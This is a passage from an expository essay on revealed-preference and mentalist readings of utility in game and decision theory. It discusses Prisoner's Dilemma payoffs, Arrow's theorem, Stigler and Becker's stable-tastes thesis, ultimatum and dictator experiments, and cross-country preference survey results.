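Lehtinen agrees that a utility number gives nobody a reason to act, but the number may still reflect a state of mind that causes the choice. Hot weather makes a thermometer read high and also melts ice cream, though the reading itself melts nothing. Similarly, Adam's desire for an outcome could both lead him to choose Hawk and explain why the modeller wrote 4. A mentalist can therefore accept Binmore's warning about utility and still say that Adam chose Hawk because he preferred the result.

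Lehtinen also agrees that Adam should play Hawk, but for a different reason. Let p be the probability that Eve plays Dove. If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Adam's expected utility is

- 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 from Hawk, and
- 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 from Dove.

Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is, so a player who maximizes expected utility chooses it. This argument doesn't define the payoffs by what Adam does in the game. It also means that someone in a real Prisoner's Dilemma could irrationally play Dove, which is impossible on Binmore's account.

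### What play leaves out

Lehtinen argues that an observer could not, even in principle, work out the payoffs by watching people play. If the theory is right, Adam and Eve both play Hawk, so the observer sees only that outcome and never sees Adam choose against a player of Dove. Adam's payoffs also include a preference for both playing Dove over both playing Hawk, which makes the game a dilemma. He never gets to choose between those outcomes, because he chooses only his own strategy and the outcome also depends on Eve's. Hausman (2015) argues similarly in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, and that no behaviour could define this preference.

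The way people play a game can even suggest the wrong preference. In another of Lehtinen's games, the first player goes left or right. The second player then chooses between outcomes A and D if the first went left, or between B and C if the first went right.

| Outcome | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

The second player would pick A after left and C after right. The first player expects this and goes left, getting A, which is worth 2 to them, instead of C, which is worth 0. An observer who concluded from this choice that the first player prefers A to B would be wrong, because B is the first player's favourite.

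Lehtinen borrows another example from Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. Darcy most wants her to accept, and would rather not propose than have her refuse. He cannot choose between acceptance and refusal, because that choice is Elizabeth's.

Binmore's own description relies on decisions outside the game, with the other player's move already known. Lehtinen accepts a version of this, in which the payoffs describe what players would choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly. But if nobody ever makes these choices, they are no easier to observe than states of mind. Some of the offers also seem impossible to make. An experimenter can offer Adam the money he would get if he and Eve both cooperated, but not the experience of Eve having freely trusted him. Darcy wants Elizabeth to say yes of her own accord, which nobody else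 can offer him.

A modeller who knows the payoffs still needs a rule for predicting play, and in many games different rules give different predictions. Binmore admits this for backward induction, the rule of reasoning back from the last move, which predicted left in Lehtinen's game. He notes that one could make any behaviour fit the rule by filling in the payoffs afterwards. Lehtinen asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Binmore's argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is hard to see how Binmore could answer.

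### The same choice from different beliefs

The best-known objection to the strict view is the argument from belief. In Guala's example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better, so the two make the same choice with opposite preferences.

Inferring preferences from choices is even harder in games, because a player's choice can also depend on what he expects others to do. Suppose Tony and Vincent both give nothing towards their neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony regrets that there will be no fair, but he thinks nobody else will contribute. He might give money if his neighbours started to. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else contributed. Their choices so far don't show this difference.

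Samuelson's original theory avoided the problem by assuming that buyers know exactly what they are buying. Without that assumption, an observer can't infer a person's preferences from a choice without knowing their beliefs, or their beliefs without knowing their preferences. If Tony goes to Bella Napoli and we know he thinks Vesuvio is open, we can guess that he prefers Bella Napoli. If we know instead that he prefers Vesuvio, we can guess that he thinks it is closed.

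A defender of the strict view could ask us to offer Tony more choices, such as bets on whether Vesuvio is open, with prizes unrelated to pizza. Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem for cases like this. If a person's preferences between uncertain options meet certain conditions, the person can be represented as maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its unit and zero point. The defender could then say that Tony's beliefs and desires simply are these probabilities and utilities.

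Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that no such theorem can define desire. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and his beliefs and desires are then replaced by those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences somehow stay the same. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although he no longer believes or wants the same things. Someone who defines desire by preference would call this impossible, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

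Inferring what a person wants from the representation requires a further assumption. Meacham and Weisberg think this assumption fails whether it is a factual claim or a definition. As a factual claim, it implies that people maximize expected utility, and the evidence is against that. The Allais choices are one example. Another is that many people will drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. One could keep the claim by counting the pleasure of a bargain, and every other impulse or bias, as part of utility. But utility would then be only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", not what we ordinarily mean by wanting something.

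This is a strong argument against reading desires off a utility function. It does not affect the more modest use of utility as a summary of preferences, which is all Binmore needs. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the related point, about rivals to expected utility theory, that representations can fit exactly the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

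### Choices that mislead an observer

Even a person whose beliefs are all true can choose in ways that mislead an observer. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and always takes the file on top without reading either. An observer who sees them pick A would wrongly conclude that they think A is the better candidate.

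Their more extreme example is someone who consistently does whatever makes them least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices can be complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent them, but that function ranks options in the reverse order of the person's desires. So consistent choices do not necessarily match desires.

Choices can still be informative when they don't reveal a simple ranking. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and costs less, and then picks from the rest. Suppose the options are these:

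| Hotel | Stars | Price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Palace | 5 | 200 |
| Harbour | 4 | 90 |
| Station | 3 | 100 |

Offered only the Palace and the Station, the traveller takes the Station. When the Harbour is also available, the traveller takes the Palace. Someone who reads every choice as a preference would have to say that the traveller prefers the Station to the Palace and the Palace to the Station. But suppose we know that the traveller first rules out some hotels and then chooses among the rest. Since adding the Harbour made the traveller switch to the Palace rather than the Harbour, the Harbour must have ruled out the Station. We can then infer that the traveller will never take the Station when the Harbour is available.

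The observer in this example works only from choices, as Samuelson wanted. But the inference depends on a psychological assumption about how the traveller decides.

### Why leave the mind out?

Many economists keep to the choice-based view despite these objections, and Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, offers them a better defence than old-fashioned behaviourism. She concedes that a modeller must describe the options in a way that fits the person's beliefs about them. Tony is choosing between a restaurant he thinks is shut and one he thinks is open, and once the model includes this, his choice is no longer misleading. But she thinks the modeller should not go on to say what motivates him.

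Her first reason is that people choose in many ways. They act from habit, impulse or a sense of duty, and sometimes after long thought. Psychologists disagree about much of this. The same formal theory also fits the behaviour of rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably different from ours. If a model fits the choices, economists can use it in all these cases by treating the causes as a black box.

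Moscati accepts these benefits but says we have to weigh them against the benefits of studying the mental processes behind choices. Such study led to prospect theory, which fits many choices better than expected utility does. The wish for generality is also a weaker objection to some mentalist accounts than to others. Hausman's account seems to exclude pigeons, but a functionalist can attribute a preference to any creature in which something plays the right role, without knowing how it works in detail.

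Thoma's other argument concerns what the preferences in a model are about. Most mornings she drinks coffee, because she likes the taste. Before an important meeting she drinks tea, because it keeps her calmer. If a model's only options are "coffee" and "tea", her preferences look inconsistent. To remove the inconsistency, the modeller needs far more detailed options, such as coffee on a morning with an important meeting when there is enough left for her flatmate. But we would ordinarily explain her behaviour using only simple attitudes, a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to the detailed options. She therefore takes the preferences in the model to be patterns of choice, from which we can try to infer the simpler attitudes that explain them.

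This is a good objection to Hausman, since nobody evaluates every combination of drinks, meetings and flatmates. It has less force against Guala, because someone can be disposed to choose tea before meetings without ever having considered the matter, just as salt is soluble before anyone drops it in water. Thoma denies that the preferences in economists' models are desires that cause choices, but she doesn't deny that desires cause choices. Her claim is much smaller than the title "mindless economics" suggests.

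The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer differently, by arguing that economics is mainly about markets, where only total demand and supply matter and individual quirks can be ignored. That may be a good reason to leave psychology out of a study of bread prices. But as Moscati points out, economists have spent much of the last forty years building models of individual decisions, and Ross's argument doesn't help us understand those.

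### Explaining, advising and judging welfare

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) argues that mentalism is preferable when we use decision theory to describe people, but that we cannot do without the behaviouristic reading when we use it to say how people ought to choose.

The case of Tom shows why the division is attractive. He wants every extra pound equally, but he is cautious enough to prefer 45 pounds for certain to an even chance of 100. If utility measured only how much he wants money, the gamble would have an expected utility of 0.5 and the 45 pounds a utility of 0.45. To maximize expected utility, he would then have to ignore his caution and gamble. If utility represents his preferences, it already reflects his caution, and the theory requires only that he be consistent.

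But consistency may be too weak a requirement. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, sets out the argument that if a theory defines preference by choice, it cannot restrict what someone does in a new situation. If Tom has never faced a choice before, whatever he picks will count as what he prefers, so he can hardly pick wrongly.

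Rubinstein and Salant think that economists who judge whether people are well off have mental preferences in mind. If someone minimizes their own happiness, for example, it would be absurd to help them by giving them more of what they choose. So Okasha's division works better for advice than for welfare, where the choice-based reading seems wrong.

### What changes for a modeller

Much of the dispute makes no difference to someone solving a game. Once the modeller has fixed the payoffs and a rule for predicting play, the calculation is the same whether the payoffs stand for choices, desires or dispositions. Hawk's payoff of 2p + 2 exceeds Dove's 2p + 1 in all three cases. It also makes no practical difference whether we call Tony's dislike of pepperoni a state of mind or a disposition with a psychological basis.

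The views differ on which evidence a modeller may use. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, a modeller should disregard the Cachan students' judgements of strength, and could not use Tony's regret about the fair as a sign that he would contribute if others did. A mentalist may use both, and so may Guala. Neither has to trust this evidence completely, since people can misreport what they want, just as they can choose by mistake.

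The readings also suggest different responses when a prediction fails. According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced people cooperate in experiments on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One explanation is that they care about the other player, so the sums of money were never their true payoffs. Another is that they are following a social norm that suits repeated dealings. A utility function can be fitted to their choices either way. But Binmore notes that behaviour changes markedly with experience, so a function fitted to beginners will predict badly once they have gained some. To know which changes to expect, the modeller needs some idea of why people cooperated. Lehtinen points out that explaining cooperation by norms is as psychological as explaining it by concern for others.

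The dispute matters most when a modeller wants to say that one outcome of a game is better than another. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each choose a or b. Both players like matching on a best, matching on b second, and not matching least. If both play b, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A player's actions can reveal that they prefer matching to not matching, but not that they prefer matching on a to matching on b, because neither player controls what the other does. An economist who says that both players would be better off at a therefore relies on a preference that no choice in the game reveals. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more broadly that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

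## Whether a theory may assume anything about what people want

To say that both players would be better off matching on a, one has to assume something about what the players want. Introductions to game theory often suggest that the theory itself needs no such assumption, because different people want different things. That explanation runs together three claims:

- The theory places no restriction on what people want, provided their preferences are consistent.
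- Nobody can know anything general about what people want.
- People in fact want different things.

Game theory places no restriction on what players want, so it can describe a player who would rather lose a hand than a finger. We can still know a good deal about what people want, including that almost nobody has this preference.

Not knowing what people want doesn't show that they want different things. Suppose three colleagues each rank three restaurants, without ties, and seal their rankings in envelopes. Until someone opens the envelopes, we don't know the rankings, but they may all be the same. Each colleague can rank the restaurants in 6 ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of rankings, and everyone agrees in 6 of them. A method of choosing a restaurant that can handle all 216 can also handle those 6. Similarly, a theory that places no restrictions on preferences also covers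 the case where everyone wants the same thing.

We can know something about what people want even though people differ. Shoemakers, for example, know roughly how many pairs to make in each size, although feet differ too. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, points out that anyone who opens a shoe factory is betting that they know fairly well how much other people value shoes. The statement that people want different things is itself a general claim about wants, so nobody could know it was true if general knowledge about wants were impossible.

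### The case for assuming nothing

Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have alternative uses, and he concluded that economics is neutral between ends. He imagined a community devoted to sensual pleasures that turns ascetic after a visit from a preacher like Savonarola. An economist can describe the change without any new theory. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises.

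The people in an economic model can be, in Robbins's words, "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists", or more likely some mixture. Someone may pay a little extra for bread because they care about their baker's happiness. A person who always buys from the cheapest seller need not be selfish. The purest cases Robbins knew were trustees, who try to get the best terms for an estate that belongs to somebody else.

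He did assume that people can put their preferences in order, which he thought too obvious to need an experiment. That assumption looks less obvious now that most people have answered the online questionnaire about holiday packages inconsistently. But he also allowed that people may have better uses for their time than making all their comparisons consistent.

Robbins also argued that economists should not expect to find lasting numerical laws about what people want. Suppose a researcher called Blank found that the elasticity of demand for herring was 1.3 in 1907–8, meaning that a 1% price cut raised the quantity people wanted to buy by about 1.3%. Demand for herring depends on fashion, incomes, transport, the other foods available, discoveries in cooking and even people's theological views. With so many influences, Robbins saw no reason to think that Blank's number would still hold some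 years later, when an official might use it to forecast that a 10% price cut would raise the quantity by about 13%.

This argument is separate from the one about neutrality. Economics could be neutral between ends even if the elasticity of demand for herring stayed at 1.3 forever. The argument also falls well short of showing that we can know nothing general about wants, since Robbins thought that rough and recent estimates were essential for applying the theory. He advised anyone who wanted to be helpful about herring to ignore Blank and collect new data.

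Kenneth Arrow had a different reason for allowing any preferences at all. He wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society, and he required it to give a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, a condition known as unrestricted domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that people need the rule before they know anyone's tastes. A club that writes its voting rules this year can't know what its members will want in ten years. If the founders knew something about those future preferences, the rule would have fewer combinations to handle. So unrestricted domain reflects the founders' ignorance and doesn't imply that members disagree.

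The entry also mentions Serge Kolm's suggestion that, even if the founders knew everyone's preferences, the justification for a rule may depend on how it would have treated people if they had wanted something else. For example, a rule that works well only because everybody happens to like the chairman is hard to defend.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule that accepts every combination of individual rankings can always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Assuming something about what people want can remove the difficulty. Duncan Black studied single-peaked rankings, where the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. People choosing an office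 temperature of 18, 20 or 22 degrees might well have such rankings. If they do, and their number is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle.

The university hiring committee's votes formed a cycle, so its members' rankings cannot be single-peaked. We can also check this directly, because nobody with a single-peaked ranking of three options on a line puts the middle one last. One member puts Brown last, another Jones and another Smith, so none of the candidates can go in the middle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends this check as an exercise.

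### Culture in the payoffs

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky complained that game theory ignores culture and that its rational man is a sociopath. He was thinking especially of the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each confess or stay silent. Rasmusen replied that culture enters through the payoffs. If people in some culture enjoy prison, or would rather confess than lie, two of them under arrest are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The modeller has to find out how the players see their situation before analysing it.

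This reply defends the theory but concedes some of its generality. Rasmusen accepts that the more people's differences matter, the narrower a model should be, because a single model for everyone in effect treats everyone as alike. The theory can describe any culture, but each culture needs its own model.

Finding out what people want is hard, but Rasmusen doesn't think it is harder for game theorists than for anyone else. After ten minutes' thought, an economist can make an informed guess about how many more oranges John will buy if the price of apples rises. Three years of government-funded research could make that guess somewhat better.

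The game theorist Roger Myerson, writing in the same exchange, objected that culture does more than shape payoffs. Suppose the police regularly arrest the same two suspects. By confessing, a suspect shortens their own expected time in jail by one day and lengthens the other's by five. If both confess, each can expect four more days in jail than if both stay silent. Because the suspects expect to meet again, the game has many equilibria, including one where each stays silent as long as the other did so last time and another where both always confess. Which equilibrium they settle into may depend on whether they see themselves as comrades or rivals.

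People who want different things can behave alike, as Tony and Vincent did over the Christmas fair. In this case, two pairs of suspects could behave in opposite ways despite wanting exactly the same things.

### The case for assuming that people are alike

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought that economists gave up too soon when they attributed differences in people's behavior to different tastes. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist should then keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, including some that are not obvious.

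To make it believable that people share the same tastes, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" changes what the tastes are for. In its account, people want music appreciation rather than concert tickets as such, and they produce it for themselves out of tickets, time and skill. Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has a "shadow price", which is what it costs a person to produce a little more of it.

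Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same fact without any change in taste:

1. A person's utility depends on music appreciation and on everything else they consume. The utility function stays the same throughout their life.
2. Appreciation depends on how much time they spend on music and how skilled they are at listening.
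3. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music produces more appreciation later on.
4. Appreciation therefore gets cheaper, and the person consumes more of it.

If we ignore ticket costs, the shadow price is w/m − A, where w is the value of an hour of the person's time, m is the extra appreciation that an hour produces, and A is the value of the time that listening now will save later by building skill.

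Suppose Rosa values her time at 12 pounds an hour. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music and gains skill worth 4 pounds to her, so a unit costs her 12 − 4 = 8 pounds. Twenty years later, she gets three units from an hour. She has fewer years left to use any new skill, so the skill she gains with each unit is worth only 1 pound, and a unit now costs 12/3 − 1 = 3 pounds. She consumes more music appreciation for the same reason that she would buy more strawberries if their price fell from 8 pounds to 3.

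She may not spend more time listening. Suppose that as a beginner she consumed 10 units of appreciation a month, which took 10 hours. If the lower price leads her to consume 24 units, she needs only 8 hours. If it leads her to consume 45, she needs 15. So practice makes her listen for longer only if her demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price.

Heroin works the other way round, because using it reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a dose once gave a user one unit of euphoria and now gives half a unit. Euphoria has become more expensive, so the user cuts back from 10 units to 8, but this now takes 16 doses instead of 10. Heroin use rises only if demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price leads to addiction, whereas people say that addiction makes users insensitive to price. They also predict that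 a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts without greatly reducing their use, while a tax on something like music would reduce use a good deal. Explaining addiction by a change in tastes doesn't lead to either prediction.

The same approach can explain why old people often adapt less than young people when their surroundings change. They have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways, and may be no more attached to tradition than the young.

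### Are they only renaming tastes?

Callahan (2001), in an article that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that this is not how we talk. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, we would say their tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker could answer that they use "taste" for something deeper than a liking for vanilla. But they would then have to say what has become cheaper, and it's hard to think of a skill that makes vanilla ice cream more rewarding.

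A more serious problem is that we can attribute any change in Rosa's listening to a change in her musical skill if nobody measures that skill separately from how much she listens. Stigler and Becker admit that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables that affect how households produce what they want. They think this is worthwhile because tastes could change in any direction, whereas prices and incomes are subject to the laws of economics, such as the law that people demand less of something when its price rises.

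That is a reasonable defence of their account of heroin, which leads to predictions about taxes, but it seems weaker for advertising. J. K. Galbraith had argued that advertisers create desires. Stigler and Becker say instead that an advertisement can convince people, rightly or wrongly, that a piece of jewellery gives them more prestige, which lowers the shadow price of prestige. It would be hard to tell from a buyer's behaviour alone whether they had a new desire for the jewellery or a new belief that it is prestigious.

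Stigler and Becker acknowledge that they leave out attitudes to risk, and they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart". In a footnote they accept that stable preferences, applied consistently, mean that people don't care less about the future merely because it is the future. They also say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. But looking for explanations in prices before tastes could be useful even if tastes differed a great deal, so its usefulness would be only weak evidence that people's tastes are alike.

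Someone modelling a game would gain little from the thesis even if it were true. Rosa and a beginner could have the same underlying tastes, but Rosa would get three times as much from a concert. If the two have to agree on how to spend an evening, the modeller must still give them different payoffs. Modellers usually describe outcomes at the level of concerts and ice cream, and people's preferences would differ as much as ever at that level.

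The idea that people are alike but face different incentives is more convincing when we can see the incentives. Wildavsky sorted people into cultural groups according to whether they trust authorities, markets, voluntary groups or nobody. Rasmusen suggests that these could be identical people in different situations. Suppose Smith is thinking of buying a computer from Jones, who might sell him a broken one. If Jones would face no penalty for this, Smith trusts nobody and doesn't buy. He buys if Jones has a boss who would punish him, if warranty law would make Jones replace the computer, or if they work in the same university department and Jones would lose his reputation. Smith would seem to belong to a different group in each case, even though he wants the same things in all of them.

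John Harsanyi, an economist who worked on both games and ethics, took the search for sameness a step further. His idea was that two people would have like preferences if their biology and their history were alike. We can write this as

uᵢ(x) = U(x, cᵢ),

where cᵢ lists everything that has shaped person i's preferences and U is the same function for everyone. Rasmusen quotes a similar thought from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke: "A Japanese raised in Riyadh would be an Arab."

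But this is close to being true by definition. If preferences have causes, and we put all the causes into cᵢ, then people with the same cᵢ will have the same preferences. No two people have the same cᵢ, though, since even identical twins have separate histories. We can't use the formula to compare Rosa's preferences with her neighbour's until somebody works out which causes matter and what effect they have. Harsanyi wanted the idea mainly for comparing one person's utility with another's, and not knowing these things is just as much of a problem there.

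### What it takes to predict a choice

The main objection to assuming nothing about what people want is that the theory then doesn't predict what anyone will do. Whether Ann keeps her ten pounds or shares them, her choice fits the theory, because whatever she does counts as what she prefers. Andreozzi (2022) writes in *Ken Binmore* that game theory makes no prediction until someone specifies the players' preferences over the outcomes.

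A theory that assumes only that people choose consistently can't rule out any single choice, but it does rule out some combinations. The shopper whose two receipts for bread and coffee broke Samuelson's restriction was inconsistent, whatever they wanted. Even to say this, we have to assume that their preferences stayed the same between the two trips.

To predict more, economists add premises about what people want. A weak premise is that people care at least somewhat about money. Robbins used it to work out what happens when a government pays a small bounty on some product. Before the bounty, producers have weighed the pay against everything else they care about, such as pride in the work, and reached an equilibrium. If money plays any part in their decisions, the bounty makes this work slightly more attractive, and output will tend to rise unless the bounty is too small for anyone to notice.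 To predict how much output will rise, an economist also needs to know how much the money matters to producers compared with everything else.

"More money is better" sounds like a stronger premise, but in games it may still not be enough. Let the numbers in Adam and Eve's Prisoner's Dilemma stand for pounds instead of utilities. Suppose Adam always likes more money for himself, but also values each pound that Eve gets at a fraction k of a pound of his own:

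| Eve's choice | Value to Adam of playing Dove | Value to Adam of playing Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3 + 3k | 4 + k |
| Hawk | 1 + 4k | 2 + 2k |

In both rows, Dove is better for Adam if k is greater than ½. So he could be very fond of money and still cooperate whatever Eve does. To predict that Adam will play Hawk, we need to assume k is below ½. Economists often set k to zero, which means players care only about their own money.

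In many games, a modeller also needs premises about beliefs. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, note that even if we know players care only about their own money, we generally can't predict what they will do without knowing what they believe. Adam is an easy case, but neither Row nor Column, who were choosing between heads and tails, had an option that was best whatever the other did.

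### Whether an experiment can refute game theory

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other accepts or rejects the division, and if they reject it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, whatever they believe about the proposer. But in many experiments, responders often reject low offers.

Eckel and Gintis take the rejection of low offers in the ultimatum game to refute the premise that responders care only about their own money. The rejections are still consistent with people choosing what they prefer, because the responders may have preferred to punish an unfair proposer. Two variations of the game support this explanation. Responders reject low offers less often when they know a computer made the offer. They also rarely reject an offer when the proposer would keep his share anyway and only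 they would lose money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory says that whether any result could refute the theory depends on what one takes the theory to be. For those who follow Samuelson, "agents maximize utility" is true by definition, so observations could show at most that the theory is of little help in describing people. Other theorists use game theory to explain how people reason about each other, which observations could refute because people may not reason that way.

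Those who want the theory to explain behaviour have to avoid making it immune to evidence. In the 1950s, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, and the players did not behave as predicted. John Nash replied that the theory was not meant for such abstract situations. Andreozzi finds the reply understandable but warns that if one can always say that the players misunderstood the game, nothing could count against the theory. It is just as easy to protect the theory by changing the payoffs after the event. When Gordon Tullock objected to one model because real players dislike risk, Myerson answered that this only called for a second model that included the dislike. That answer is reasonable as long as the second model also makes predictions that could fail.

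Binmore tries to avoid the trap by saying in advance which experiments count. The game must be simple, the pay must be adequate, and the players must have time to learn by trial and error. He thinks people under these conditions end up playing as if they cared about little besides their own money. For example, when players can contribute to a common fund and have no way to punish those who don't, contributions start high but fall close to zero as the game is repeated. His claim could turn out to be false, but it is about what people want and how they learn, so disproving it would not disprove the mathematics of games.

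He also explains fairness in the ultimatum game. Andreozzi illustrates the explanation with a version in which a proposer divides 4 euros and can offer either 2 or 1. Suppose that 90% of proposers offer 2 and 90% of responders would reject 1. A proposer who offers 2 gets 2 euros. One who offers 1 gets 3 euros one time in ten, or 30 cents on average, and soon learns to be fair. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains 1 euro one time in ten, or 10 cents on average, and so has little reason to change. As more proposers become fair, this gain shrinks. Fair offers could therefore last a long time even though everybody is learning to make more money.

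This explains the fair offers better than the rejections. A responder who rejects an offered euro knowingly gives up money, and Eckel and Gintis cite experiments in which large sums and repeated play make little difference to this. In a Slovakian study, rejections fell slightly over ten rounds when about ten days' wages were at stake, and hardly at all for smaller sums. Binmore could still say that responders bring habits from everyday life, where letting people cheat you once invites them to do it again.

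Experimenters can try to separate wants from mistakes by replacing the other players with computers. In common-fund games, many people seem willing to contribute if others do. But Andreozzi reports that when Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play against computers that contributed at random, a large fraction still matched the computers' contributions. It is hard to see how matching a computer could satisfy a preference for fairness, so at least some of these players were probably confused.

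An experimenter can also test whether people are consistent without assuming that they are selfish. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Eckel and Gintis describe a version by Andreoni and Miller in which the experimenters taxed or subsidized gifts, so that giving away a pound might cost the giver more or less than a pound. The participants' choices met the consistency conditions of revealed preference. If we estimated k, the value Adam places on a pound in Eve's hands, from such choices, we could use it to predict whether he plays Dove. A wrong prediction would then be harder to explain away by saying that he wanted something else.

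## How much people's preferences have been found to differ

Finding out whether people want different things takes surveys and experiments. Two people can give different answers because they want different things, but also because they believe different things, live in different circumstances, or one of them made a mistake. Researchers therefore need ways to tell these causes apart.

### Six traits in 76 countries

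The Global Preference Survey covers 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*) chose its questions by running experiments with real money and keeping the survey questions whose answers best predicted what people did in the experiments. Gallup then surveyed about 1,000 people in most of the countries with these questions, as part of its 2012 World Poll.

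| Trait | Example of a question | Share of variation that lies between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Would you rather have a payment today or a larger one in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Risk taking | Would you rather have a sure payment or an even chance of a fixed prize? | 9.0% |
| Returning favours | How expensive a present would you give a stranger who took you where you were going? | 12.0% |
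| Punishing unfairness | How willing are you to take revenge, even at a cost? | 7.0% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |

For patience, each person made five choices between money today and more money in a year. The later payment went up or down depending on the previous answer, so five answers sorted people into 32 levels. Falk and colleagues combined this result with people's own rating of how willing they are to wait.

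The last column shows how much of the variation among individuals would remain if everyone had their country's average score, which is only about a tenth. For patience the share is 13.5%, so the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two people from the same country is about 93% of the difference between two people from anywhere in the sample (√(1 − 0.135) ≈ 0.93).

Some of the variation within countries must be error, because people misread questions or answer on a whim. These errors mostly cancel out in a country's average but not in one person's score, so they make people in the same country look more different than they are. Researchers can estimate the error by asking the same people twice. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, the correlation between the answers equals the share of the variation that is real. Falk and colleagues report that this correlation is typically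 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs. At 0.5, half the variation in patience would be error, and countries would account for 13.5%/0.5 = 27% of the rest. Even at 0.33, which they consider very pessimistic, countries would account for only 41%.

In 95% of the countries, women were less willing than men to take risks, after allowing for age and self-rated skill at maths. But the average gap was only 0.17 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a man would be more willing to take risks than a woman of the same country, age and self-rated skill about 55% of the time, so the average gap is a very poor guide to any particular man and woman. The link between age and patience is less consistent across countries. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the middle-aged are the most patient, while elsewhere patience falls steadily with age.

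Some of the differences in scores reflect things other than what people want. Falk and colleagues point out that trust is at least partly a belief about other people. And someone who takes the money today may be behind with the rent rather than impatient. The interviewers told people to assume there was no inflation, and the sums depended on each country's median income, but rich and poor people in the same country were still asked about the same sums. The scores do predict behaviour, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise. In almost all countries, for example, patient people are more likely to save, although being short of money could explain both an impatient answer and a lack of savings.

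### Sharing at different prices

Experimenters can control circumstances better, because they set the price of being generous. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students play a dictator game with taxed and subsidized gifts, in which they divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. Each student did this 8 or 11 times, with different numbers of tokens and different point values for keeping and giving them. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid 10 cents a point.

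Here is what three kinds of people would do with 60 tokens. The student's points are s and the partner's are o.

| What the student wants | Utility function | Points (s, o) if a token is worth 1 kept or 2 given | Points (s, o) if a token is worth 2 kept or 1 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most for themselves | s | 60, 0 | 120, 0 |
| Equal amounts | the smaller of s and o | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| The largest total | s + o | 0, 120 | 120, 0 |

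In the last column, someone who wants the largest total looks just as selfish as someone who cares only about their own points. Telling them apart requires observing their choices at two or more prices.

Of the 176 students, 40 fitted the first function exactly, 25 the second and 11 the third, which together is 43%. Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to whichever function came closest, and then 47% of all students were more or less selfish, 30% wanted equality and 22% wanted the largest total. For the inexact students, they estimated one utility function per group:

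U = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ)^(1/ρ).

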